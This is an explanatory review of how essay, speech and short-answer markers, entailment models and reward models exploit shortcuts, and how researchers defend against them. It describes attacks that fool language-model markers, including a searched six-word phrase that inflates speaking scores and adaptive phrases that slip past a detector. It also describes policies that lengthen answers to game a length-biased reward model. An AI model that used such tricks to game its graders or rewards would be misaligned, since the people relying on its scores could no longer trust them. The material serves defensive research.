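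Half of the test essays were altered, a far higher share than in a real exam. On the question with the weakest of the three published results, the detector caught 99% of the altered essays, but 16% of the essays it flagged were unaltered. These figures imply that it flagged about 19% of unaltered essays. If 100 of 10,000 candidates cheated, a detector with the same rates would flag 99 of them and nearly 1,900 honest candidates. With the rates from the best of the three questions, it would flag about 400 honest candidates.

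To detect shuffled and otherwise damaged essays, Singla and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 on ordinary essays. They used it to measure how unexpected the words of each new essay were, and a second program flagged essays with unusual values. This method caught at least 98% of shuffled essays, all of the BABEL gibberish and 80% to 83% of essays with swapped synonyms, while flagging only about 1% of ordinary essays. It is trained only on ordinary essays, so nobody has to anticipate the attack.

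The researchers also ran a small pilot at a large language-testing company, where three experts and 20 test-takers tried to fool the marker the company was using. The detectors caught most of the repetition, gibberish, invented words and added trigger words, with an average F1 score of 0.89. For bad grammar and repeated parts of the question, the F1 score was only 0.48. Honest candidates also make grammatical mistakes and often begin an answer by restating the question, so they are hard to distinguish from cheats.

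### Phrase-level adversarial training

Philip and Tashu (2024), in *Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring*, retrained the marker. Their program picks out an essay's most important sentences, finds the most distinctive word in each and removes a phrase around it. The language model BART then writes a replacement. At a 30% "generation ratio", six words of a 20-word sentence are new.

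The altered essay keeps the original's score, so the replacement phrases must not make it better or worse. To check this, Philip and Tashu used a language model that predicts the missing words in an essay given its grade. They divided the new phrase's probability under the essay's own grade by its highest probability under any other grade, and kept the phrase only if the ratio was above a threshold.

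The study tested three markers on four questions from the ASAP essay collection. One used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the other two used recurrent networks, a Bi-LSTM and a Bi-GRU. The attack test set contained the original test essays and half as many altered ones. The table gives the agreement with the human scores (quadratic weighted kappa), averaged over the four questions at the 30% setting.

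| Marker | Ordinary training, original essays | Ordinary training, original and altered essays | Augmented training, original and altered essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.731 | 0.630 | 0.788 |
| Bi-LSTM | 0.745 | 0.628 | 0.795 |
| Bi-GRU | 0.740 | 0.618 | 0.792 |

The attack lowered agreement by 0.10 to 0.12, and retraining raised it by more than that. The recovery was more uneven at the 40% setting. On one question, the Bi-GRU marker's agreement fell from 0.828 to 0.609 under attack and rose only to 0.638 after retraining.

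The same program produced the altered essays for training and for testing, with no held-out attack. The gain therefore shows that the markers learned to score essays containing this program's phrases, but we can't infer from it how they would handle padding, added keywords or shuffled sentences. Philip and Tashu also claim better performance without attacks, but they never tested the retrained markers on ordinary essays alone. The first and last columns of the table come from different sets of essays, so comparing them can't show whether this claim is true.

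The mix of grades may explain part of the results. Philip and Tashu made more altered essays for rare grades, which a marker has seen few examples of in training. An ordinary marker could then do worse on the attack set just because the set contains more essays with rare grades, and a retrained marker could do better because it has trained on more of them. Adding unaltered copies of the rare essays in the same proportions would have shown how much the new phrases contributed.

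Keeping the original score is also questionable. When raters in the attribution study compared essays with and without swapped synonyms, they wanted a lower score for the swapped version in 78% of cases. If the new phrases also make an essay worse, training on them with the original score teaches the marker not to penalise the change, which is the overstability Singla and colleagues found. The filter could add to the problem because it favours phrases typical of the essay's grade, so the new examples would repeat any links the marker has already learned between certain words and grades.

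Yoo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *DREsS*, lowered the scores of altered essays instead. They worked with essays by students at a South Korean college who were learning English. Starting from essays that had scored at least 4.5 out of 5, they created worse versions by bringing in sentences from other topics, swapping sentences around or inserting ungrammatical ones, depending on whether the score was for content, organisation or language. The number of changes followed a formula:

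changes = number of sentences × (5 − target score) / 5

A 20-sentence essay with a target score of 3 thus gets eight changes. The formula is simple and may not match what a teacher would deduct, but Yoo and colleagues tested the markers only on real classroom essays. Adding the damaged essays raised agreement with the teachers' total scores from 0.551 to 0.685 for a BERT marker and from 0.563 to 0.691 for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. The 45% improvement that Yoo and colleagues report also includes the gain from adding essays from other collections.

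The evidence from Yoo and colleagues is the reverse of Philip and Tashu's. It shows that altered essays can improve the marking of ordinary ones, but the paper reports no test of whether the markers became harder to fool.

### A six-word phrase for a speaking test

Many speaking tests turn the recording into text before a neural network scores it, so the same kinds of attack apply. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks On Spoken Language Assessment Systems* (2020), Raina, Gales and Knill searched for a single phrase that would raise any candidate's score on part of a business English test. They used a simpler marker to pick 100 promising words. They then added each word in turn to the end of 200 candidates' transcripts, kept the one that raised the average score most, and repeated the process to choose the next word of the phrase.

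Adding a six-word phrase to the transcripts of 202 other speakers raised their average score from 3.49 to 4.33 out of 6, and a 20-word phrase raised it to about 5.7. Adding the same number of random words had no such effect, so the gain didn't come from the extra length. Nobody said the phrases aloud in the test, and a spoken phrase might work less well because the speech recogniser's error rate was close to 20%.

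The best of four detectors compared the neural marker with an older type that calculates its score from features chosen by experts. The six-word phrase raised the older marker's average only from 3.88 to 4.02, so a large gap between the two scores was a sign of an attack. Raina and colleagues then acted as an adaptive attacker and searched for phrases that stayed below the detector's threshold. These still raised the neural marker's average to 4.15, almost 80% of the original gain. The attacker kept 87% of the gain against a detector based on unexpected wording, the principle that Singla and colleagues later used for damaged essays.

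### Bringing a marker's reliance on length down to the human level

Candidates can think of simple tricks, such as talking for longer, without using a search program. In a 2002 study of the essay marker e-rater, the most successful attempt to trick it was an essay that repeated the same paragraphs 37 times. The essay got the highest possible score from e-rater and the lowest from a human reader. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) describes a change to the loss function that is meant to make such tricks less rewarding in tests for learners of English.

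Gao and colleagues first measured how closely scores followed word count, using Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical. Among 300 test submissions from an online practice site, the correlation with word count was 0.659 for human scores and 0.872 for a marker built on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. For a second marker, which scored the audio directly, the correlation with speaking time was 0.705, against 0.450 for human scores. The researchers call it a shortcut when a marker's correlation with a feature is much higher than the human one.

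Some earlier methods penalise a marker for responding to a particular input, but word count isn't an input here. ModernBERT receives a transcript and picks up its length indirectly. Gao and colleagues therefore penalise the correlation between the final scores and the feature:

loss = −ρ(marker's scores, human scores) + λ × ρ(marker's scores, word count)

Here ρ is Spearman correlation, calculated with a smooth approximation of the ranks so that a network can be trained on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0.13, a marker with correlations of 0.761 with human scores and 0.874 with word count has a loss of −0.761 + 0.114 = −0.647. A marker with correlations of 0.740 and 0.659 has a lower loss, −0.740 + 0.086 = −0.654, so training would lead to the second marker despite its lower correlation with human scores.

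The loss function doesn't include the human correlation, so Gao and colleagues trained markers with different values of λ, up to 0.30, to find where the correlation dropped to the human level. It did so at about 0.13 for word count and 0.17 for speaking time. They describe the drop in accuracy as minimal for text and moderate for audio, but show it only in charts. They found both λ values on the evaluation data, so another test or group of candidates might need different ones.

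The target is the correlation between human scores and word count, 0.659, because length is partly a fair sign of ability in speech, as it is in essays. A marker whose scores had no correlation with word count could reach a correlation with the human scores of at most √(1 − 0.659²) = 0.752, even if it judged everything else perfectly. The ordinary ModernBERT marker reaches 0.758. For exams where cheating is a serious concern, Gao and colleagues offer a stricter setting that pushes the marker's correlation with word count below the human level but reduces accuracy more.

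A marker's scores can correlate with word count more strongly than human scores do even if the marker doesn't overweight length. Human scores also reflect qualities that the marker misses and some inconsistency between examiners, and both weaken their correlation with word count. If a marker predicts the human scores as well as it can, its remaining errors should be unrelated to word count. Its correlation with word count is then roughly the human correlation divided by its own correlation with the human scores. For ModernBERT this gives 0.659 / 0.758 = 0.87, almost exactly the measured value, so the marker may be missing much of what examiners hear besides length. Candidates could still exploit the link with length, but if so, the penalty makes honest candidates' scores somewhat less accurate in order to discourage cheating.

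*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) applied a similar check to French exam essays and found almost no gap. It used reference scores adjusted for differences between raters. Compared with those scores, individual raters' scores had correlations with features such as word length that were on average 0.01 lower, and the models' scores had correlations that were 0.01 higher. A developer would have little reason to add a penalty in that case, at least for the features studied.

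The penalty applies only to features the developer names in advance. Gao and colleagues argue that this covers the usual forms of cheating, because any advice a candidate can follow, such as "speak for longer", describes something a computer can measure. Penalising word count also lowered the score's correlation with the closely related number of different words. The correlation with the speech recogniser's confidence in the words, a rough sign of clear pronunciation, changed little until λ became large. The penalty would probably not stop the six-word phrase from 2020, since six words add little to a typical response of 79 words and random words had no effect.

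Gao and colleagues also didn't test the retrained markers on padded or repetitive speech. Their results cover only people who were speaking normally, and a marker can match the human correlation for those people while still giving higher scores to someone who repeats a sentence ten times.

### Markers built on large language models

A large language model can mark responses from written instructions, without training on human scores. Gao and colleagues tried this with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Its scores agreed with human scores about as well as ModernBERT's did (0.755 against 0.758), but their correlation with word count was only 0.733. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model with no training on the task has had no chance to learn its shortcuts. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured long responses more than the examiners did.

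This accuracy doesn't carry over to every test. In mid-2024, Yoo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark their students' essays. Its agreement with the teachers was 0.304 without examples and 0.428 with five, compared with 0.685 for the trained BERT marker.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system that combines the two approaches. They work for the testing company Acuity Insights and built the system themselves, for a test in which students explain how they would handle difficult situations at work or university. Versions of GPT-5 judge whether a response shows particular behaviours, such as finding a way to resolve a conflict. A simple regression, trained on human ratings, then turns these judgements into a score from 1 to 5. The system is not meant to reward length or style.

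The researchers altered 545 real responses, which had an average score of 3.11, and scored them again. Pasting in a second copy of the whole response lowered the average to 2.82, whereas the same change had raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale in an earlier study of a transformer-based marker. Restating the scenario made the responses 77% longer but left the average almost unchanged at 3.12. Spelling mistakes had little effect until the researchers changed more than 30% of the characters, by which point a person could barely read the text. The system penalised off-topic responses heavily.

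One addition, the sentence "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", did raise the average, to 3.28. The spread of the scores also shrank, so weak responses probably gained the most. The effect is small, but this was one typical stock phrase, and the researchers hadn't searched for the most effective one. Raina and colleagues found their six-word phrase by trying hundreds of combinations, and nobody has reported a similar search against this system.

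It is also unclear whether language models remain less reliant on length after developers train them directly on human scores. If Gao and colleagues are right about why Qwen relied less on word count, such training could bring the shortcut back. They suggest applying their penalty to trained language-model markers next. Yoo and colleagues trained one such marker, Llama 3.1, but report only how well its scores matched teachers' scores.

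## Textual entailment models and the word-overlap shortcut

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor". Researchers often treat short-answer grading as the same task, with the student's answer as the premise and a reference answer as the hypothesis. The student's answer counts as correct if it implies the reference answer.

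Entailment models tend to learn the shortcut of predicting entailment when two sentences share the same words. A grader that used this shortcut could accept "Koalas eat bamboo and pandas eat eucalyptus", which is wrong but contains every word of the model answer, "Pandas eat bamboo and koalas eat eucalyptus".

Researchers developed several of the main forms of loss-function shaping to counter this shortcut, and reward-model developers later used one of them, the product of experts, against the answer-length shortcut. The entailment experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and mostly used BERT base, which has 110 million parameters, so we can't infer from their scores how much the same losses would help a large language model.

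### The HANS test set

Most of these models learned from MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Crowdworkers read a premise and wrote hypotheses for it, and reusing the premise's words was probably the easiest way to write one that followed from it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The label was entailment in 2,158 of these pairs and one of the other two labels in 261, so the rule "same words means entailment" is right for 89% of them. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation only in the premise, such as the premise "I don't care" with the hypothesis "I care". A model can label those correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation while still using the first.

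McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test set in which the rule is right exactly half the time. It has 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence templates, in three groups:

- In the word-overlap group, the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- In the subsequence group, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not imply "The lawyer danced".
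- In the constituent group, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not imply "The actor slept".

The HANS study tested four models: one that ignores word order, one that reads words in sequence, one that uses a grammatical tree, and BERT. BERT was the most accurate on ordinary MNLI test pairs, at 84%, and the others scored between 67% and 77%. On the HANS pairs where the premise implies the hypothesis, all four were right at least 93% of the time in every group. On the half where it doesn't, guessing would have given 50%, but BERT was right for 16% of the word-overlap pairs, 4% of the subsequence pairs and 16% of the constituent pairs. The other three models scored no higher than 11% in any group.

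Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MNLI and averaged 76% on it, while three linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers' accuracy was about the same on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so they were not following the overlap rule.

BERT misclassified every pair in which the subject and object were swapped, although the same pre-trained model had been able to distinguish subjects from objects in earlier tests. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed the failure mostly to the training data, in which few examples required the model to use grammatical information.

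### Four ways to change the loss

All four methods start with a bias-only model. For word overlap, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* used a linear classifier with five features, such as the percentage of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Below, y is the true label, and p_main(y) and p_bias(y) are the probabilities that the main model and the bias-only model assign to it.

Ordinary training minimises −log p_main(y). Each training step raises the main model's score for the true label, and the negative gradient of the loss with respect to that score is 1 − p_main(y). If the model already gives the true label a probability of 0.99, this gradient is only 0.01, so the example has almost no effect on the score.

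Suppose for simplicity that there are only two labels, and that the training data contains the banker pair, which is an entailment, and the pair about the doctors and the lawyer, which is not. Both pairs have complete overlap, so the bias-only model assigns "entailment" a probability of 0.9 for each. The main model assigns it 0.6 for each. Under the ordinary loss, the push is 0.4 for the banker pair and 0.6 for the lawyer pair.

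**Reweighting** gives each pair a weight of 1 − p_bias(y), as in the example of the 100 essays:

loss = −(1 − p_bias(y)) × log p_main(y)

A weight of 0.1 cuts the banker pair's push from 0.4 to 0.04, while a weight of 0.9 cuts the lawyer pair's push only from 0.6 to 0.54.

Reweighting needs a bias-only model that is clearly right on some examples and clearly wrong on others. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* tested a planted token that usually ruled out one of the three labels but didn't help choose between the other two. The bias-only model then gave the true label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example, so all examples got nearly equal weights. When the token became random, an ordinary model's accuracy was 68.1%, and reweighting raised it only to 70.4%. The product of experts reached 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained without the misleading token.

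The **product of experts** adds the logarithms of the two models' probabilities and turns the sums back into probabilities:

p_combined = softmax(log p_main + log p_bias)

loss = −log p_combined(y)

For the banker pair, the products are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for entailment and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for the other label. Dividing 0.54 by their sum gives entailment, the true label, a combined probability of 0.93. The push on the main model is 1 minus that, or 0.07, which is small because the bias-only model was already right. The lawyer pair has the same products, but its true label is the other one, so the combined probability of the true label is 0.07 and the push is 0.93.

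The two methods diverge as the main model improves. Once it gives the correct label of the lawyer pair a probability of 0.9, reweighting applies a push of only 0.09. Under the product, the main model's 0.9 and the bias-only model's 0.1 cancel out, so the combined probability is 0.5 and the push is also 0.5. The main model therefore has to become very confident to outweigh the bias-only model, which the developer discards after training.

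Training with a bias-only model can lead to overcorrection. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* added one token that usually matched the label and a second that showed when the first was random. The main model learned to recognise the random cases and cancel the bias-only model's contribution in them. On its own, it still used the shortcut in reverse, giving the label named by the first token a probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given it about 33%.

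The **learned-mixin** method addresses this by letting training decide how much to rely on the bias-only model for each example:

p_combined = softmax(log p_main + g(x) × log p_bias)

g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h))

Here h is the list of numbers in the main model's last hidden layer, and w is a list of learned weights. The formula keeps g above zero. The method is the same as the product of experts when g = 1 and approaches ordinary training as g nears zero. In the experiment with two planted tokens, g fell almost to zero where the first token was random, and the overcorrection disappeared.

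Training can push g towards zero on every example, which lets the main model learn the shortcut. On one question-answering dataset, g averaged only 0.13. A variant called learned-mixin+H discourages this by adding a penalty on the entropy of softmax(g(x) × log p_bias). This entropy is highest when g is zero, because the bias-only part is then the same for every label. The researchers used the test data to choose the strength of this penalty, so the variant's scores are probably higher than a developer could expect in practice.

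Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, objected that all these methods throw away much of what the model could learn from easy examples. Their alternative, **confidence regularisation**, keeps every example at full weight but makes the target less certain when the shortcut works. It first trains a teacher, a model identical to the main one, in the ordinary way. It then softens the teacher's probabilities:

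target(j) = p_teacher(j)^(1 − β) / Σ p_teacher(k)^(1 − β)

The sum runs over all labels k, and β is p_bias(y). The main model trains on these targets with cross-entropy. If β is close to 1, all labels get nearly the same target, and if β is 0, the teacher's probabilities don't change.

Suppose the teacher assigns the true label a probability of 0.95 for both pairs. For the banker pair, β is 0.9 and the target drops to 0.57, so the loss pushes the main model's probability of 0.6 down slightly. For the lawyer pair, β is 0.1 and the target drops only to 0.93.

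| Loss | Push, banker pair (overlap gives the right label) | Push, lawyer pair (overlap gives the wrong label) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Reweighting | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Product of experts | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Learned-mixin with g = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Confidence regularisation | −0.03 | 0.53 |

Confidence regularisation relies on the teacher having learned the exceptions. Softening never changes which label has the highest probability, so if the teacher labels the lawyer pair as entailment, the main model trains towards that mistake.

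### Gains on HANS and losses elsewhere

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* compared most of these losses on BERT, averaging eight training runs for each. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The HANS scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs are averages over the three groups.

| Training | MNLI | HANS, all pairs | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 62.4 | 98.4 | 26.4 |
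| Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | 77.7 | 60.6 |
| Product of experts | 83.0 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 71.2 |
| Learned-mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 | 98.1 | 29.9 |
| Learned-mixin+H | 84.0 | 66.2 | 96.1 | 36.2 |

Accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.3 points, but the two methods with the largest gains on HANS also made BERT much worse at recognising real entailments. With the product of experts, accuracy rose by 45 points on non-entailed pairs and fell by 34 on entailed ones. Much of the apparent progress is thus a general shift towards predicting "not entailed". A grader with the same shift would reject more answers that use the right words, whether those answers were wrong or correct.

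In experiments by Utama and colleagues, confidence regularisation raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 61.1% to 69.1% and left its accuracy on MNLI development pairs at 84.3%. The product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set, mostly on examples that the bias-only model could solve. Putting the bias-only model back after training restored the MNLI accuracy but also brought back the poor performance on HANS.

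Part of the gain from confidence regularisation has little to do with the shortcut, since training on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities alone raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%. The full method also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on MNLI from 9.0 to 5.4 points, which would be useful for a grader that sends uncertain answers to a human.

Confidence regularisation helped much less on a task with a stronger shortcut. Utama and colleagues trained BERT to decide whether two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing, then tested it on PAWS, a set of question pairs with nearly the same words and often different meanings. Ordinary BERT recognised 9.8% of the pairs with different meanings. Confidence regularisation raised this to 19.8% and the product of experts raised it to 49.9%, but the product of experts also reduced accuracy on pairs with the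 same meaning from 96.9% to 71.0%.

Word overlap alone was enough to classify almost 80% of the Quora training pairs. The bias-only model gave the true label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI, so most of the softened targets carried little information about the answer. Changing the loss can make better use of the exceptions to the shortcut in a dataset, but it can't add missing ones. Adding 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data helped, and confidence regularisation then reached an overall accuracy of 77.1% on PAWS, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary BERT trained on the same data.

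### Adding sentences with subject and object swapped

The first remedy McCoy and colleagues tried was also to supply exceptions. They added 30,000 pairs made from the HANS templates to MNLI, and BERT then scored 100% in every group of HANS and did no worse on MNLI. This test was about as easy as possible because the same templates produced the training and test pairs, so they repeated the experiment with some templates held out.

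BERT scored 100% on pairs with swapped subjects and objects without having trained on that template. But when the researchers left out entailed pairs with a passive premise, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", accuracy on those pairs fell to zero, from 100% before any augmentation. The training data still included non-entailed pairs with passive premises, and McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT learned to treat every passive premise as a sign of non-entailment, which would mean that the added examples had replaced one shortcut with another.

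Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer examples and took them from MNLI instead of from HANS templates. They took hypotheses with a subject and an object, swapped the two, and labelled the new sentence as not following from the original. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". This method gets some labels wrong, as when "The buyer met the seller" does imply "The seller met the buyer", but accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

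With 1,215 such pairs, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed word-overlap pairs rose from 28% to 73%. On pairs with subject and object swapped, the construction Min and colleagues had added, it rose from 19% to 100%. It also rose on other constructions:

- Premises with a phrase such as "behind the manager" rose from 41% to 89%.
- Premises with a relative clause, such as "who the tourists saw", rose from 33% to 83%.
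- Premises with two nouns joined by "and" rose from 45% to 81%.
- Passive premises rose only from 1% to 13%.

The other two groups improved much less. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 5% to 23% in the subsequence group and from 13% to 18% in the constituent group. Half of the subsequence gain came from one construction, illustrated by "The managers heard the secretary resigned", which does not imply "The managers heard the secretary". Accuracy on this construction rose from 2% to 50%.

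Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented subjects and objects, and that a few hundred examples were enough to make it use this information for entailment. The medium-sized set of 405 pairs, about 0.1% of MNLI, worked almost as well as the full set of 1,215. For passives, they think BERT may lack the necessary representations.

Shuffling the words did not help Min and colleagues, although Ding and colleagues found shuffled answers to be the best training material for a short-answer grader. This may be because Ding and colleagues always gave a shuffled answer a zero, while Min and colleagues shuffled both sentences and labelled the pair at random. A model may learn from random labels that nothing follows from jumbled words, but it doesn't learn from them that a different order can change the meaning.

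The swapped pairs, all non-entailments with complete overlap, also lowered accuracy on entailed word-overlap pairs from 96% to 77%. A mixed set of 405 pairs, half swaps and half passive versions of sentences, lowered it only to 92%. Many of the passive pairs were true entailments that shared most of their words, so overlap was a less reliable sign of either label. Of the augmented sets that Min and colleagues list, the mixed set had the best overall HANS score, 65%.

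Loss changes and augmentation helped with different parts of HANS. For each group, the table shows the average of the accuracies on entailed and non-entailed pairs, before and after each defence, so a general shift towards answering "not entailed" doesn't count as an improvement.

| Defence | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 72.7 → 72.7 | 53.7 → 64.6 | 60.8 → 70.3 |
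| Product of experts | 72.7 → 67.5 | 53.7 → 66.2 | 60.8 → 70.1 |
| Confidence regularisation | 72.4 → 73.3 | 52.7 → 66.5 | 57.9 → 67.2 |
| 1,215 swapped pairs | 62 → 75 | 52 → 54 | 56 → 58 |

Measured this way, none of the three loss changes improved results much on the word-overlap group, and the product of experts made them worse. The swapped pairs improved that group by 13 points and barely affected the other two groups. It is unclear why the loss changes failed on the word-overlap group. MNLI has even fewer exceptions to the subsequence rule (72) than to the word-overlap rule, so a lack of exceptions can't be the whole explanation.

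The starting scores differ because BERT's results on HANS vary a lot between training runs. On non-entailed word-overlap pairs, ordinary BERT scored 16% in the original HANS study, 28% in the study by Min and colleagues and 49% in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. Differences of a few points between studies therefore mean little.

### Letting a weak model find the shortcut

*Learning from others' mistakes* used TinyBERT, which has only 4 million parameters, as its weak model. TinyBERT was trained on the same data as the main model and had to learn the shortcut without being given its features.

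On HANS, TinyBERT almost always followed the overlap shortcut, correctly classifying 99.8% of entailed pairs but only 0.4% of non-entailed ones. The researchers also examined 1,000 training pairs that it got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction where the hypothesis contained a negation, and in another 43%, it had predicted entailment where the sentences shared many words. People had already identified both shortcuts by hand. The researchers noticed a possible third, in which words such as "dull" and "boring" led the model to predict contradiction.

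Training BERT through a product of experts with TinyBERT raised accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 26.7% to 56.4%. Accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98.1% to 81.1%, and accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 81.4%. The drop on MNLI is larger than with the hand-built bias-only model, probably because TinyBERT, which reaches 67% accuracy on MNLI, also uses some legitimate evidence. Adding the ordinary training loss back in led to a smaller drop on MNLI (to 83.3%) and a smaller gain on non-entailed HANS pairs (to 41.4%).

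*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) limited the weak model's training data instead of its size, using a full BERT trained on only 2,000 MNLI examples. The results with a product of experts were very similar, at 80.7% on MNLI and 55.2% on non-entailed HANS pairs. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) replaced the separate model with a bias-only part built from the main model's own early layers. They trained both together and got competitive results on tests like HANS.

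Developers can use these methods without identifying the shortcut, but they still need training examples on which it fails. In another test in *Learning from others' mistakes*, the researchers added a token to the training pairs and increased the share of pairs in which it matched the correct label. The product of experts helped as long as the token was sometimes wrong. As the share approached 100%, the weak model made almost no mistakes for the main model to learn from, and the defence stopped working.

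### The shortcut inside a debiased model

A better score on HANS shows that a model's predictions depend less on word overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested whether the model's internal representations also contain less information about overlap. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict whether all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise from the list of numbers that BERT computes for each sentence pair.

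They used a compression score to measure how easily the probe could do this. The score is the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers without the probe, divided by the number needed with it. A score of 1 means the probe doesn't help, and higher scores mean the information is easier to extract.

For word overlap in MNLI, BERT's score was 1.9 before any training on entailment and 3.2 after ordinary training. Models trained with debiasing losses, including the product of experts and confidence regularisation, had scores between 3.6 and 4.9. All of them did better than ordinary BERT on the non-entailed HANS pairs, so they relied less on overlap even though they represented it more clearly. When Mendelson and Belinkov made reweighting more severe by raising the weight 1 − p_bias(y) to higher powers, overlap became still easier to extract.

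They repeated the analysis with other datasets and with a shortcut based on negative words. In six of seven combinations, the models with the largest gains on the challenge tests tended to be those from which the shortcut was easiest to extract. Each comparison involved only six to eight models, and there were exceptions. For example, on SNLI, an older entailment dataset, confidence regularisation improved HANS scores but made overlap slightly harder to extract than in ordinary BERT. The easier extraction seen in most combinations doesn't seem to come from richer representations in general, since probe results for nine grammatical properties, such as tense, changed little.

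One possible explanation is that a model needs to detect a shortcut to correct for it. In the experiment with two planted tokens, for example, the main model could cancel the bias-only model's contribution only by tracking the misleading token. Mendelson and Belinkov also point out that accessible information isn't necessarily harmful. A model has to detect "not" to interpret a negated sentence, even if the word is a poor reason to predict a contradiction.

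If a developer trains the model further, a grader that still represents word overlap clearly might quickly return to using it once the new training data rewards doing so, although Mendelson and Belinkov didn't test this. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) also found that existing debiasing methods made shortcuts easier to extract, and introduced a new method, DCT, that made them harder to extract.

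## Reward models that prefer long answers

A reward model's loss falls as it scores the answers raters chose further above the ones they rejected. If raters choose the longer answer more than half the time, the model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores.

Longer answers can have a very small advantage in preference data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that the longer answer won 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT, a dataset in which people compared long answers to general questions. A reward model that only counted words would minimise its loss by scoring the longer answer 0.23 points higher, which lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.687. But a language model trained on this reward can gain the extra points on every prompt by writing more.

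### How much of the improvement came from length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on rewards learned from three datasets: WebGPT; Stack, which ranks answers to technical questions by readers' votes; and RLCD, in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse replies in a dialogue. The models' answers grew longer with all three datasets.

They measured how much of the rise in reward came from length by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the bins. The 0.02 figure is somewhat unreliable because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In another run, a stronger penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, and 15% of the gain was unrelated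 to length, rather than 2%.

They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that uses only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 156-token answer gets a reward of 1 and a 78-token answer gets 0.5, regardless of content. For the win rates in the table, simulated human raters built on OpenAI models compared the model's answers before and after this training.

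| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain unrelated to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Even if the simulated raters also favoured long answers, that can't explain the whole result. When Singhal and colleagues took eight answers from the untrained model and kept the longest, the answers they kept averaged 141 tokens on WebGPT but won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on length alone won 56% with answers averaging 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by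 being more descriptive. If so, some of the improvement was real, even though the reward depended only on length.

### Balancing the data, and what it costs

A developer could remove the shortcut by discarding pairs until the longer answer is preferred in half of those that remain. Singhal and colleagues did this separately for each size of length difference. They also tried data augmentation that doesn't target length. It pairs an answer that raters rejected with an answer to a different prompt, and labels the rejected answer as better because it at least addresses the original prompt. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by the correlation between reward and length among eight answers to the same prompt.

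| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced for length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing brought accuracy on WebGPT close to guessing. Part of this drop may mean the model became worse at judging quality, since length can be a fair sign of quality in answers, as it is in essays. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding it may be legitimate. However, the held-out pairs also contain the raters' bias, so a model that stops rewarding length will lose accuracy on them even where the raters were wrong to favour the longer answer.

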